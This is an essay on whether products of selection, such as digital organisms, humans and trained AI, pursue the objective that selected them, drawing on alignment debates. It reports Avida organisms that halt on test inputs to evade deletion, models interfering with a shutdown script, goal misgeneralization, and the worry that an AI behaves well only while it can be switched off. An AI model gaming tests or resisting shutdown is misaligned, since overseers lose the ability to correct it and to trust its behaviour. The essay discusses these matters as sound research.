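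But some of the perfect scorers had only two internal elements and two motor elements, each either on or off, so they could hold at most four bits of information. In a similar task, a version with ten internal elements carried only about 0.6 bits of information about its surroundings beyond what its sensors supplied at that moment. Albantakis concludes that these creatures seem to need little stored knowledge of their world, and doubts that the rule describes anything within them. The perfect scorers' networks also differed, with feedback loops in six of the 13 populations and only forward signals in the others. Knowing a creature's score and behaviour was not enough to tell which kind of network it had.

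Organisms need not share their breeder's goal, as with the pigeon fancier's birds. Similarly, AI developers act as breeders when they keep some models and discard others, but the models need not share the developers' goals. Human motives are also products of selection, but they need not match its results.

### The organisms that stopped copying when tested

Avida is similar to Tierra and is also seeded with a hand-written program that copies itself. Its organisms can earn extra processor time by performing logical tasks on input numbers, so its designers specify only part of the selection explicitly.

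Lehman and colleagues report that Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations. Mutations that made organisms copy themselves faster interfered with this work, so he tried to remove them. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, put the mutant in an isolated test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. If it was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

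Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Mutants that copied faster on every input were deleted, but some copied faster on ordinary inputs and stopped copying when they received the test's numbers. These mutants passed the test and outbred the rest of the population.

Ofria changed the test so that its inputs varied as they did in the main population. This helped, but copying rates still rose slowly because some organisms now randomly performed or skipped the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could still benefit from the task afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism in the main population that would have copied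 itself faster than its ancestors.

Ofria wanted to keep copying rates from rising. His rule selected for organisms that did not copy quickly during the test, while the rest of the system still favoured fast copying. The organisms carried code that halted in response to certain numbers. Lehman and colleagues call this "playing dead", as if in front of a predator. The phrase is a good guide to when the organisms would stop, and it describes an as-if goal. A generative goal of escaping deletion would require something in the organism that compared its options by their effect on its survival, and a rule of the form "if these inputs, stop" makes no such comparison.

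### The creatures that ate their young

In the early 1990s the computer scientist Larry Yaeger built Polyworld, which *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) describes as a complex virtual ecology. Agents with small neural networks move around a flat landscape, collecting energy, fighting and mating. Every action uses energy. An agent that runs out dies, and dead agents turn into food.

Yaeger hoped that lifelike foraging and breeding would evolve. But in an early version of Polyworld, parents lost no energy by giving birth, so each newborn was an extra source of food. One species evolved to stay in one place and mate, and its members ate their young or mated with them to produce more. In Polyworld's published design, parents must supply a newborn's energy from their own stores, so they can't gain energy overall by producing young and eating them.

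The simulation selected any inherited wiring that left many descendants under its faulty energy accounting, whether or not the creatures bred in order to eat their offspring. Each network took in a strip of coloured pixels, a reading of its own energy and a random number, and used them to set the strength of seven built-in behaviours, including eating, mating and attacking. An agent that tended to mate and attack whenever another agent was close would breed and eat its offspring, even if nothing in its network linked mating to a later meal.

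Polyworld also shows that a system said to have no fitness function may contain one. According to *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures* (2011), natural selection alone guides evolution once a population sustains itself by mating. But the paper also says that when two agents try to mate while the population is at its maximum, the system makes room for the newborn by killing the agent with the lowest score on a hand-written fitness measure. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) describes a version without that rule, which the researchers feared would bias the results. They still calculated the score, but it did not affect which agents lived.

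### Filling in the function afterwards

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, argued that evolution with a preset score is a dead end because the organisms "are not free to invent their own fitness functions". He thought freely evolving programs would find ways to exploit each other, and that these would bring "implicit fitness functions" nobody would have thought of. Programs invent fitness functions only in the sense that a change in the surrounding programs changes which mutants spread.

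One might reply that all these systems have the same fitness function, and it is survival. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, explain what is wrong with that. Their subject is whether a single number can capture fairness in human societies, but the point is general. They observe that any process at all can be described as maximising this function:

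*f*(outcome) = 1 if the outcome is what actually happens, and 0 otherwise

If a function takes its highest value for whatever happens, a falling stone maximises it, and a rising stone would too. Nobody can use such a function to choose anything, because calculating its value requires already knowing the result. Kloumann and Tygert say that survival has the same defect in a complicated system, because it does not fully specify what is being optimised "except after the fact".

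At the start of a Tierra run, an engineer could not use the rule "favour whatever survives" to choose between a program of 80 instructions and one of 45 that has lost the ability to copy itself unaided. An observer can say that the shorter program was fit because it lasted, but only after the run. By contrast, an engineer can calculate the block-catching score for any creature before deciding whether to breed from it.

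### Can anyone map the slope in advance?

A serious objection to this argument is that selection without a written fitness function may still push a population in a direction that somebody could work out from the rules. On this view, the population evolves toward higher values of an implicit fitness function, and "survival" is a loose name for those values.

Ray's own results support the objection. He reasoned that where programs compete for processor time, selection would presumably favour those that needed less of it to copy themselves. The ancestor needed 839 processor steps for its first copy. With the slicer set to favour small programs, evolution produced a 22-instruction program that needed only 146, a 5.75-fold improvement. The expected direction can be worked out from the rules without looking at the survivors. "Only in hindsight" is therefore false if it means that nobody can forecast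 anything about implicit selection.

The word "survival" is far from enough to make this forecast, however, because the outcome also depended on the slicer's setting. In long runs where the setting favoured neither small nor large programs, program length stayed near 80 instructions for a long time and then abruptly moved to roughly 400 to 800. Even with identical settings, some runs stopped improving at 22 instructions and others at 27 or 30.

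The parasites are harder to place on a fitness slope, because their success changes the slope. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a host takes 800 steps to make a copy and a parasite takes 500, but the parasite succeeds only when a host is within reach, which is true for a fraction *h* of its attempts. In 1,000 steps the host makes 1.25 copies and the parasite makes 2*h*, so the parasite multiplies faster as long as *h* is above 0.625. But as parasites replace hosts, *h* falls, and below 0.625 the hosts multiply faster, so neither program has a fixed fitness relative to the other. When Ray put the ancestor and its 45-instruction parasite in the same memory, their numbers rose and fell in repeating cycles.

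A defender of the slope can legitimately include the current population in the calculation, as in the example above, and biologists routinely do. The result is a rule for predicting which type will increase next, given these neighbours and settings. It is a propensity in Mills and Beatty's sense, and observation can refute it. But it has to be recalculated as the population changes, and it no longer describes a single objective for the whole process.

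Populations do not always evolve toward higher fitness, even when part of the fitness function is written down. In an Avida experiment led by Richard Lenski, organisms were rewarded for the difficult task of checking whether two 32-bit numbers were equal. The ability evolved in about half the populations. Along several of the successful lines of descent, some mutations had made organisms less fit, and in two cases a mutation had cut fitness by half. Those mutations turned out to be steps toward the new ability, and a rule that kept only improvements would have rejected them.

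When populations do evolve toward higher immediate fitness, the change can hurt them later. Lehman and colleagues report that when researchers allowed mutation rates in digital organisms to evolve, mutation stopped entirely. Most mutations are harmful, so organisms whose offspring had fewer of them did better in the short run, but their descendants were much less able to adapt. An engineer trying to make the population last in a changing world would have kept some mutation.

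Replicators were possible in the SUBLEQ language, and one planted in a soup usually thrived. But until a first copy existed, no string had any advantage in being copied, and soups without a planted replicator stayed almost completely random.

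## Human beings, products of selection with aims of their own

Few digital organisms have anything that could count as a goal, but human beings have goals and can describe them. Humans are also products of natural selection, which makes them the best-studied test of whether a product of selection pursues the result that made its ancestors successful. Biologists usually describe that result as *inclusive genetic fitness*, an organism's success at passing on its genes, including through its effect on the reproduction of its relatives, weighted by how closely they are related. Almost nobody tries to maximise it. Writers on AI have argued for years about what this implies for machines, because developers train them by strengthening whatever scores well.

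### Executing adaptations

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides wrote that individual organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularized the line. An adaptation is a mechanism that spread because it helped earlier generations to reproduce. Past selection explains why a person has the mechanism, but selection can't adjust what the person does at the moment of decision. The mechanism produces the behaviour in response to present circumstances.

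Tooby and Cosmides illustrate the difference with a woman who salts her eggs. Someone who thinks of people as fitness-maximisers would ask how the salt increases her fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what taste for salt she inherited, if any, and how that taste matched the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, when most human adaptations took shape.

They accept that some inherited mechanisms work by seeking goals, but expect these to be goals such as "stay warm" or "protect your infant". They think a goal like having as many offspring as possible is probably impossible to build into any computational system. This is too strong, since a person can adopt that goal, and a few men have pursued it through sperm banks. But it would be hard to learn from experience, because an animal has made most of its decisions by the time its grandchildren can be counted.

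In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) discuss unrelated children in Israeli kibbutzim who grew up together in small groups from infancy and, as adults, showed little sexual interest in each other. The proposed explanation is an adaptation that dampens sexual interest in anyone with whom a person lived closely in the first few years of life. Among hunter-gatherers, those companions were often siblings, and avoiding them prevented inbreeding, but in the kibbutzim the same adaptation ruled out suitable partners.

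A researcher who assumed that people maximise fitness would look for a hidden benefit in avoiding childhood companions as mates. The researcher might suggest that strangers make better mates because they are easier to deceive than childhood friends. Tooby and Cosmides warn that one can always construct such a story by adding circumstances until the behaviour looks advantageous. Their own explanation doesn't require a present benefit. It predicts that the avoidance depends on living together early in life, whether or not the children are related, and this prediction could prove false.

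IBM's chess computer Deep Blue looked for winning moves by executing instructions. One objection is therefore that "executing" and "maximising" describe the same process at different levels, and that organisms may maximise fitness by executing adaptations. But the two cases differ when circumstances change. Deep Blue could compare moves in a new position by how well they served the aim of winning. The mechanism in the kibbutz children did not compare partners by how many children they were likely to have, so nothing corrected it when childhood companions were not their siblings.

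### Sugar, contraception and birth rates

Taste is the usual everyday example. Calories were often scarce for our ancestors, and a liking for sweet and fatty food helped them get enough. The encyclopedia entry *adaptation executors* points out that if taste buds tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. They don't, because the inherited preference persists where food is cheap.

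Contraception seems to show the same thing about reproduction. The desire for sex once led fairly reliably to pregnancy, but people can now satisfy it without having children. The global fertility rate has meanwhile fallen from 3.31 live births per woman in 1990 to 2.25, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself in the long run without immigration. According to N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*, which uses United Nations data, 131 of 237 countries and areas, with 68 per cent of the world's people, were below that level in 2024. Chamie's *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (2026) reports that the American rate has reached a record low of 1.6.

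The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think that humanity's fertility rate is probably below replacement as of 2026, for the first time. In an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they report that most of the fall in fertility has been outside the rich countries, and among women with less money and schooling. They find that none of the usual explanations fits this pattern, and conjecture that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap. Whatever the cause, fertility has fallen much faster than genes could have changed, so the same inherited desires are producing fewer children in new conditions.

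Birth rates alone are weaker evidence than they seem. Parents who have two children and invest heavily in them might in principle end up with more descendants than if they had a larger family, like a bird that hatches only as many chicks as it can feed. Selection also depends on differences in reproduction, so a fall in birth rates that affected everyone equally would leave relative fitness unchanged.

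The better evidence is that people pass up obvious opportunities to spread their genes. Some sperm donors have fathered hundreds of children. A man who would otherwise have two could have a hundred times as many by doing the same, with little effort. Most men could work this out, but hardly any act on it. If passing on genes were their overriding goal, clinics would have far more volunteers than they could accept.

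Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, thinks contraception is a poor example of human desires diverging from what selection favoured. Parents limited their families long before modern contraceptives. Anthropologists have reported that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and fieldworkers among the Ayoreo of Bolivia recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Foragers, who must carry small children from camp to camp, tend to have small families, while farmers, who can put children to work, have larger ones. Sotala thinks people inherit separate desires for sex, for having children and for looking after them, among others, and a way of weighing these desires that responds to circumstances. In his view, modern conditions change the weights but leave the desires much the same.

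One critic replied that infanticide is a very bad substitute for contraception because it comes after a dangerous pregnancy that uses a great deal of energy. This explains why contraception can have large effects even among people who could already limit their families. But it doesn't refute Sotala's main point that children were always one aim among several.

Surveys also suggest that many people still want children for their own sake. Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis* describes a United Nations Population Fund survey of 14,000 people in 14 countries, most of whom considered two or three children ideal. Nearly one in five expected to have fewer than they wanted, or none. So the birth rate is low partly because some people can't have as many children as they want. Still, people could raise many more than two or three, and someone maximising fitness would do so.

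### Was fitness ever the objective?

The argument so far depends on the assumption that evolution "optimised" humans for genetic fitness and that humans then failed to adopt that objective. Sotala rejects this assumption, arguing that fitness measures how strongly selection is favouring a trait, and that the favoured traits keep changing.

His example is a person who breeds peppered moths because they like pale ones. Suppose one gene controls colour. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of the pale allele, 48 have one pale and one dark, and 16 have two dark. The breeder keeps every moth that looks pale enough, which means all 36 of the first group, 36 of the second and 8 of the third. If each of these passes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation, the numbers are as follows:

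| Allele | Copies before | Copies after | Fitness (after ÷ before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | 120 | 5,400 | 45 |
| Dark | 80 | 2,600 | 32.5 |

The pale allele's share rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent, and its fitness is higher. The breeder wanted pale moths, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was optimising for fitness and that paleness happened to help. The fitness figures measure how strongly the breeder's preference affected the result. Sotala adds that the arithmetic is the same if birds remove the conspicuous moths.

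The trait that selection favours can also reverse, as it did for England's peppered moths once the air was clean again. In some bacteria, the favoured trait changes in a cycle. A strain that makes both a toxin and its antidote kills its competitors and takes over. Because all the survivors are immune, making the toxin now wastes energy, and bacteria that have lost it multiply faster. Making the antidote is then wasteful too, so bacteria without it take over. This leaves the population defenceless, and a strain that makes both can invade again. Sotala concludes that no single target of selection lasted long enough for us to expect minds devoted to it.

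In a long reply, a critic accepts most of these facts but disputes the conclusion. The critic argues that whichever colour helps moths survive and reproduce becomes common, so survival and reproduction are closer to what the process optimises than either colour is. The critic agrees with Sotala about the breeder, who chooses a colour and then arranges for moths of that colour to reproduce. But the critic says the causes run the other way in the wild, where the background and the birds determine which colour helps a moth reproduce.

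The critic compared this with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that learned to play the board game Go. A tactic that beats weak opponents may fail against better ones, and training will then favour another, but the objective is still to win. Sotala answered that AlphaGo's training always rewarded winning, and so kept pushing the program towards one kind of result, whereas the bacteria are more like a player rewarded for winning until it wins consistently, then for losing until it loses consistently, and then for winning again.

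A third contributor to the debate proposed a way to connect the two descriptions. An animal whose ancestors met both cold and warm seasons can evolve the rule "if it is cold, grow long fur; otherwise, grow short fur". Selection favoured the whole rule even while the favoured length of fur was changing. In principle, one could expand "maximise fitness" into a huge list of such rules, one for every situation. No animal has the full list, because a larger brain needs more energy and unused rules tend to decay. Selection therefore leaves organisms with a short list of rules that worked in the conditions their ancestors met.

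The critic is right that fitness, unlike colour, explains why selection reversed when the soot cleared, and a biologist can use it to forecast the next reversal from the state of the trees. Sotala is right that selection leaves an organism with particular traits, such as wing colours in moths and tastes and attachments in people. Even if fitness was the objective in the critic's sense, one has to find out which traits spread before predicting what anyone will want.

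### Does success in numbers count?

The AI researcher Katja Grace thinks that critics of human evolution's record are looking at the wrong result. Grace takes natural selection, in its broadest sense, to favour whatever tends to exist, including ideas, tools and even rocks at the bottoms of mountains. Although few of us have large families, humans may be doing astonishingly well by that standard, because humanity has a fair chance of spreading through the galaxy and lasting for a very long time. Grace acknowledges that we may destroy ourselves first.

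Jacob Cannell makes a stronger claim in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend, and the "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI's abilities increase suddenly and its good behaviour fails to keep up. Many people who fear it cite human evolution as a precedent. Cannell replies that human evolution is an example of successful alignment. If a typical species of great ape scores 1 for the number of copies of its genes, he puts humans more than 10,000 times higher. With about eight billion people alive, that would make a typical ape species smaller than 800,000. Cannell judges success by this score alone, so he considers it irrelevant that people don't think about fitness when they eat or have sex. He adds that some people, such as nobles anxious about their bloodlines, do appear to seek descendants deliberately.

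Cannell also argues that if intelligence regularly led species to stop reproducing, archaeologists should have found the ruins of civilisations built by dinosaurs or elephants that then died out. The lack of ruins is good evidence that few species have developed technology. It is weak evidence of how such species tend to fare, because humans are the only known case, and nobody could be discussing the question on a planet where the only technological species had already died out.

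Several people who replied to Cannell objected to his measure because selection within a species favours genes that increase their share, whatever happens to the total. One of them imagines a gene whose carriers reproduce slightly more than others, but which makes everyone in the species reproduce slightly less as it spreads. As an invented example, suppose carriers always leave 10 per cent more copies than non-carriers. When the gene is rare, non-carriers leave 1.05 copies each and carriers 1.155. When it is nearly universal, the figures are 0.85 and 0.935. If the gene starts in half the population, its share will exceed 99 per cent within 50 generations, as type A's did in the opening example, and the population will then be shrinking by about 6.5 per cent a generation. A gene with the opposite effects would disappear, however much it might have enlarged the species.

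Another reader objected that a measure based on shares gives absurd results. A gene that cut a species from a million members to ten would get a perfect score if all ten survivors carried it. But the absurdity comes from selection itself, which can drive a species to extinction because no one is directing it. Cannell answered that the choice of measure does not affect his point, because humans are a success by any reasonable measure. He also thinks competition between groups and between species works against such harmful genes. It does to some extent, but a critic replied that the great majority of selection occurs among genes within a species, where the harmful gene wins.

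Even on Cannell's measure, a large population doesn't show that its members were trying to be numerous. There are billions of us largely because people wanted food, safety and healthy children, and became very good at getting them. Similarly, a species might meet Grace's standard by spreading to other planets, even if none of its members had adopted that standard as a goal. They might have been curious, or wanted to live longer because survival helps with almost any goal.

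Some of Cannell's readers expect the fall in birth rates to correct itself, because people who love having children will leave more descendants than people who don't. This is plausible if the difference is heritable and conditions stay the same for long enough. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find no sign of a correction yet. They separate the worldwide component of fertility from trends specific to each of 236 countries, and 219 of the national trends are downward, with none levelling off. In any case, a forecast about which people will become common gives no one alive today a reason to want more children.

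### From selection to training

Sotala later separated two arguments that people draw from human evolution. The weak argument starts from the fact that behaviours that once increased fitness persist after they stop doing so. Its conclusion is that developers who train an AI to pursue X in one setting have no particular reason to expect it to keep pursuing X when the setting changes enough. The strong argument starts from the claim that humans now do things completely divorced from what evolution selected them for. Its conclusion is that a trained AI will probably depart so far from X that its developers would hardly recognise their aim in its behaviour.

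Sotala accepts the weak argument and rejects the strong one. He thinks most people still pursue what their ancestors pursued, including children, status, company and good stories. He also thinks training may work better than evolution did, because developers can reward the same thing from the start, while selection favoured a mixture of traits that changed over time. The desire to look after one's children is a closer parallel to what developers are trying to produce, and it has lasted well.

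The critic who brought up AlphaGo replied that the weak argument is enough to cause concern. Some human drives, such as curiosity and the fear of death, specify almost nothing about how to act. For most of history people could do little about epidemics, but then, within a few generations and without any new drive, they learned to mass-produce vaccines and eradicated smallpox. An AI with an equally abstract drive might behave well while people can switch it off and very differently once they can't, without its drive changing. Sotala answered that people in the distant past would have understood the wish to end a disease and might have cheered the doctors. That is reassuring about drives that were benign to begin with, but it doesn't help developers tell whether a system has acquired one.

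The dispute continued in January 2025, when the researcher Steven Byrnes published a long review of the "sharp left turn" debate. He set out the case from human evolution, then said that it is not a great analogy for building advanced AI. Later that year Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a fellow AI theorist, put the analogy near the centre of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of their examples is sucralose, a sweetener that satisfies a taste for sugar while supplying almost no energy. Few people studying our ancestors' diet would have predicted that humans would one day manufacture it. The philosopher Will MacAskill objected in a review that nothing in evolution was trying to make creatures that would pursue fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas AI developers will be trying to do the equivalent.

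MacAskill's objection considerably weakens the strong argument. AI developers can anticipate a change of setting, train for it, test the result and start again, and nothing comparable happened in human evolution. How far humans have drifted is therefore a poor guide to how far an AI will drift. Humans are also a single case, and people who look at the same facts disagree about whether to call the drift large or small.

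The weak argument still holds, because even a deliberate test may fail to distinguish the intended goal from others that produce the same behaviour. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a simulated mouse by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze, and always put the cheese in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the upper right. They had rewarded it for reaching the cheese throughout training, so a change in what was rewarded can't explain the mistake.

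The training criterion did not determine which goal the mouse would learn, but its training history largely did. In every maze, training had reinforced moves towards the same corner, where the cheese was. Similarly, the kibbutz children inherited a response to early companions because, in the past, those companions were usually siblings. Knowing only that the mouse was rewarded for reaching cheese would have led an observer to predict the wrong destination. An observer who also knew where the cheese had always been could have identified two possible goals, the cheese and the corner, and moved the cheese to see which one the mouse pursued.

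## Three theories of how survival becomes an organism's own goal

Moving the cheese showed what the simulated mouse was pursuing. A real mouse that bolts from a cat seems to be pursuing survival, but theorists disagree about what inside the mouse makes it bolt. It might be a collection of separate alarms, a running estimate of the animal's prospects, or a tendency to avoid improbable situations.

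### Tests that stand in for death

The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that organisms carry *vicarious selectors*, internal tests that reject a bad action before it can kill them. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the example of an animal that bites into a bitter berry. Many poisons are bitter. If animals could not taste them, those that ate poisonous berries would die, and natural selection would slowly make berry-eaters rare. An animal that dislikes bitterness spits the berry out and survives.

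Heylighen, a cyberneticist, finds such tests at every level of life. A cell membrane admits some molecules and keeps others out. A bacterium changes direction when food gets scarcer or poison gets more concentrated. Selectors that evolved later tend to let organisms act further in advance. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn bush, while memory and sight let it avoid the bush altogether. Heylighen holds that organisms never combine the results of these tests into a single score. An animal approaching food may flee at the crack of a twig because fear has overridden its hunger.

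The tests can be wrong, since some poisonous fruit is sweet. We would therefore expect an animal to follow the cue even when it is misleading. Ken Mueller and colleagues showed this in 2005 by putting a bitter receptor into the taste cells that mice normally use to detect sugar. The mice became strongly attracted to the bitter substance, although the substance itself had not changed.

Campbell's idea explains how an animal can avoid a danger it has never met and does not understand. It fits Tooby and Cosmides' view of organisms as adaptation-executers, since the animal is trying to get rid of a taste and needs no goal of survival as such. Heylighen also describes a general "drive" towards self-maintenance underneath the selectors, but the selectors alone can explain his examples.

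### Do language models lack the drive?

Heylighen infers that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no drive to survive. His argument has four steps:

1. Organisms continually produce their own components, and they die if this process stops.
2. Because the process is fragile, selection has given organisms a drive to protect it.
3. Language models do not maintain themselves. Data-centre staff keep the power on, and if it failed, a model would stop without trying to restore it.
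4. People select models for usefulness, which favours pleasing users over lasting.

He concludes that we can dismiss scenarios in which a selfish AI wants to overpower or eliminate humanity.

The argument gives good reason to doubt that language models have anything like an animal's hunger or fear. But the conclusion also requires that only self-production and natural selection can lead a system to protect itself. A robot vacuum cleaner doesn't build itself, yet it returns to its charger when its battery runs low, because an engineer gave it a battery check that works like a vicarious selector.

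Heylighen's own account suggests that training could also be a source of self-protection. He argues that models absorb human ethics by learning to continue human texts, so a model asked to complete "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly condemn the killing. But those texts also describe many people, and some fictional computers, who fight to stay alive. If imitation can pass on ethics, it can presumably pass on self-preservation too. Heylighen calls what models learn "acquired preferences" rather than "inherent values", but an acquired preference can still affect a system's behavior.

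Heylighen also doubts that a model would protect itself as an instrumental goal, because no system could work through every possible obstacle to its aim. A chess game with 30 options at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. This rules out exhaustive planning, but chess programs plan selectively and still protect their queens, which are useful in almost any plan for winning. To protect itself, a model would only have to predict that a shutdown would interrupt its work. In 2025 the research group Palisade Research reported that some models had interfered with a shutdown script while working on a set of problems. That doesn't show that the models have an animal's drive to survive, but it counts against concluding that a model without such a drive is safe.

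### An estimate of one's own fitness

Campbell's selectors each respond to one kind of thing. *Active causation and the origin of meaning* (van Hateren, 2013) proposes that organisms also have an overall estimate of their own fitness, which is spread through their physiology, and that they vary more when this estimate is low.

He starts with a model of ordinary natural selection. Each organism has a heritable trait *h*, and the environment favours a value *E* that drifts unpredictably. In *Extensive fitness and human cooperation* (2015), he suggests thinking of *h* as inherited body weight. An organism's true fitness, its expected number of offspring per lifetime, is

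*f* = 3 × exp(−(*h* − *E*)² / 50) × exp(−*N* / 10,000)

where *N* is the size of the whole population. Fitness is highest when the organism's weight matches the favoured weight, and it falls as the population becomes crowded. The number *n* of organisms of each type then changes as follows:

τ × d*n*/d*t* = Λ ∗ (*f* × *n*) − *n*

Here τ is a typical lifetime, *f* × *n* represents births and the final *n* represents deaths. The operation Λ ∗ spreads the offspring over neighbouring types in a bell curve of width λ, which measures how much they differ from their parents. In ordinary selection λ is fixed. Van Hateren makes it depend on the organism's own estimate of its fitness, written *f̂*:

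λ = 3.6 / (*f̂* + 0.1)

In a population of 5,000 organisms with accurate estimates, an organism has a fitness above 1, enough to more than replace itself, if its weight is within about 5.5 units of the favoured weight. The table gives the share of offspring born inside that range under van Hateren's rule and under a fixed spread of 2, which he found to be close to the best fixed value.

| Parent's distance from favoured weight | Fitness | Spread under the rule | Offspring in range, under the rule | Offspring in range, fixed spread |
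|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 1.9 | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 1.10 | 3.0 | 56% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 10.4 | 26% | 1.2% |
| 15 | 0.02 | 29.9 | 13% | 0.0001% |

The rule makes little difference to organisms that are doing well, and it is slightly harmful at a distance of 5. At a distance of 10, it makes each offspring about 22 times as likely to land in the good range. Most of these badly matched parents still leave no offspring, but the few lines that recover can multiply exponentially. Van Hateren ran 100 simulated contests against populations whose fixed spread ranged from 0.5 to 3.5, and the population using the rule won every one. Errors of about 10 per cent in the estimate had little effect.

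He applies the same idea to behaviour within a lifetime. An organism continues its current behaviour when its estimate is high and switches to another at random when the estimate is low, much as a bacterium changes direction when conditions worsen. Animals with advanced nervous systems can simulate several actions before acting and compare the expected results.

### Why only the estimate can be a goal

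Populations with a fixed mutation spread often reach high true fitness too. *What does Maxwell's demon want from life?* (van Hateren, 2014) calls this an "as if" goal and compares it to saying that an excited physical system "tends to" fall to a lower energy state. True fitness affects which organisms remain, but no organism in the basic model changes what it does in response to its fitness.

The estimate is different because it is part of the organism and controls how much the organism or its offspring will change. Lineages move quickly away from types with low estimates and stay longer at types with high ones. The same mechanism can also draw a population towards types that have no fitness advantage. In another simulation, van Hateren gave every fourth type a small mutation spread and the rest a large one. The population concentrated at the types with the small spread, although they were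 no fitter. He argues that lineages with such arbitrary goals would not last in nature, because lineages whose estimates track true fitness would outcompete them.

Whether this amounts to a real goal depends on the version of the model. A generative goal ranks options, but the simplest version only keeps a good state and changes a bad one at random. That version does more than Ofria's digital organisms did when they halted on certain inputs, because the estimate keeps correcting the result, but it does less than a person choosing an exit from a burning house. The version in which an animal compares simulated actions clearly qualifies as a real goal.

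The loop also occurs in machines. In the 1940s the cyberneticist Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that rewired itself at random whenever its readings left a set range and stopped when they returned. Van Hateren reserves genuine goals for systems whose estimate of their own fitness is under evolutionary pressure to match their true fitness. That restriction concerns how a goal arose, and it is hard to see why this should affect whether the system is pursuing the goal now.

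In this model, even an organism's goal is expected reproduction, and survival matters only as a means to it. A salmon that breeds once and dies could have a high estimate of its expected reproduction as it swims upstream.

Van Hateren's main biological evidence is that cells under stress mutate more. Biologists dispute whether this is an adaptation or a side effect of damage and hurried repair. An experimenter could trigger the internal signal for starvation in well-fed cells. If those cells mutated more, that would show that they were responding to the signal and not only to actual harm.

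People are a harder case because they often pass up chances to reproduce. Van Hateren proposes that human fitness includes "extensive fitness", which counts producing people who resemble oneself in behaviour, for example by teaching. In his simulations, organisms that helped others with similar behaviour outcompeted organisms that helped only those with the same heredity. But if a childless teacher is also pursuing fitness, it is hard to name a way of life that would be evidence against the theory.

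### The warning about artificial agents

Van Hateren (2015), in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized in Artificial Agents*, advises against using this loop to give machines goals of their own. The machines would have to reproduce by themselves, and would occasionally multiply exponentially, causing what he calls "a plague". They would compete with living things, including people, for resources. Their overall goal of fast reproduction would be unrelated to human purposes and would probably conflict with them.

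He also considers giving the machines a harmless goal, such as moving fast. A robot with this goal would estimate how fast it can move, and change more when it is slow. If people choose which robots get copied, the arrangement resembles animal breeding, though van Hateren thinks it would be unethical to control highly intelligent agents this way and that they would resist. If the robots copy themselves, a robot whose internal goal has shifted slightly towards copying will leave more copies. Unless engineers can isolate the goal from change, he expects it to turn into the goal of reproduction "gradually, but inevitably", and faster in more intelligent agents.

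This reasoning is sound for machines that copy themselves and pass on changes in their goals. "Inevitably" is too strong if error-checking can keep such changes very rare, and van Hateren himself thinks the goal could conceivably be isolated. He also does not simulate the drift. The argument gives no reason to expect the same drift in a machine that never reproduces, such as a single agent that learns from a reward for staying alive.

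### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle concerns what things must do if they exist. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) contrast this with many biological theories, which concern what things must do in order to exist. Schwarz, in *The lure of free energy*, notes that the theory began as an account of the visual cortex and grew to cover even "the very possibility of life".

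The theory's central quantity is *surprisal*, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of a state or sensation for that kind of thing. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) warns that this is distinct from the feeling of surprise. A fish on dry land is in a state of high surprisal whatever it feels. The argument, simplified, runs as follows:

1. A "thing" has a statistical boundary, so that its inside and its surroundings affect each other only through that boundary.
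2. For as long as it exists, it has characteristic states, and the probability of each state stays the same.
3. Random disturbances keep pushing it away from its most probable states. If nothing carried it back, the probabilities would spread out.
4. On average it must therefore move back towards probable states, which are the ones with low surprisal.

Random jolts keep moving a marble about in a bowl of syrup. If the jolts have strength Γ = 2 and the marble drifts back towards the centre at a speed of half its distance *x*, its positions settle into a bell curve with a variance of Γ ÷ 0.5 = 4. Surprisal at distance *x* is then *x*²/8 plus a constant, and its slope is *x*/4. Multiplying the slope by −Γ gives −*x*/2, which is the drift. The marble moves as if it were minimising surprisal, but we worked out the surprisal from where the marble tends to be.

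An organism usually can't calculate surprisal, because that would mean considering every possible cause of what it senses. It could work with *variational free energy*, which is easier to calculate and never lower than surprisal:

*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D*

Here *s* is the sensation, and *D* measures how far the organism's guess about the cause is from the best possible guess. Suppose a fish sees the water darken. Beforehand, the probability of dusk was 90 per cent and that of a nearby predator was 10 per cent. Dusk darkens the water 20 per cent of the time and a predator does so 80 per cent of the time. The surprisal is −ln 0.26, or about 1.35. If the fish guesses that the two causes are equally likely, *F* is 1.43. If it guesses correctly that the chance of a predator is 31 per cent, *F* falls to 1.35. The fish can't lower *F* further by guessing better, but it might by swimming to brighter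 water.

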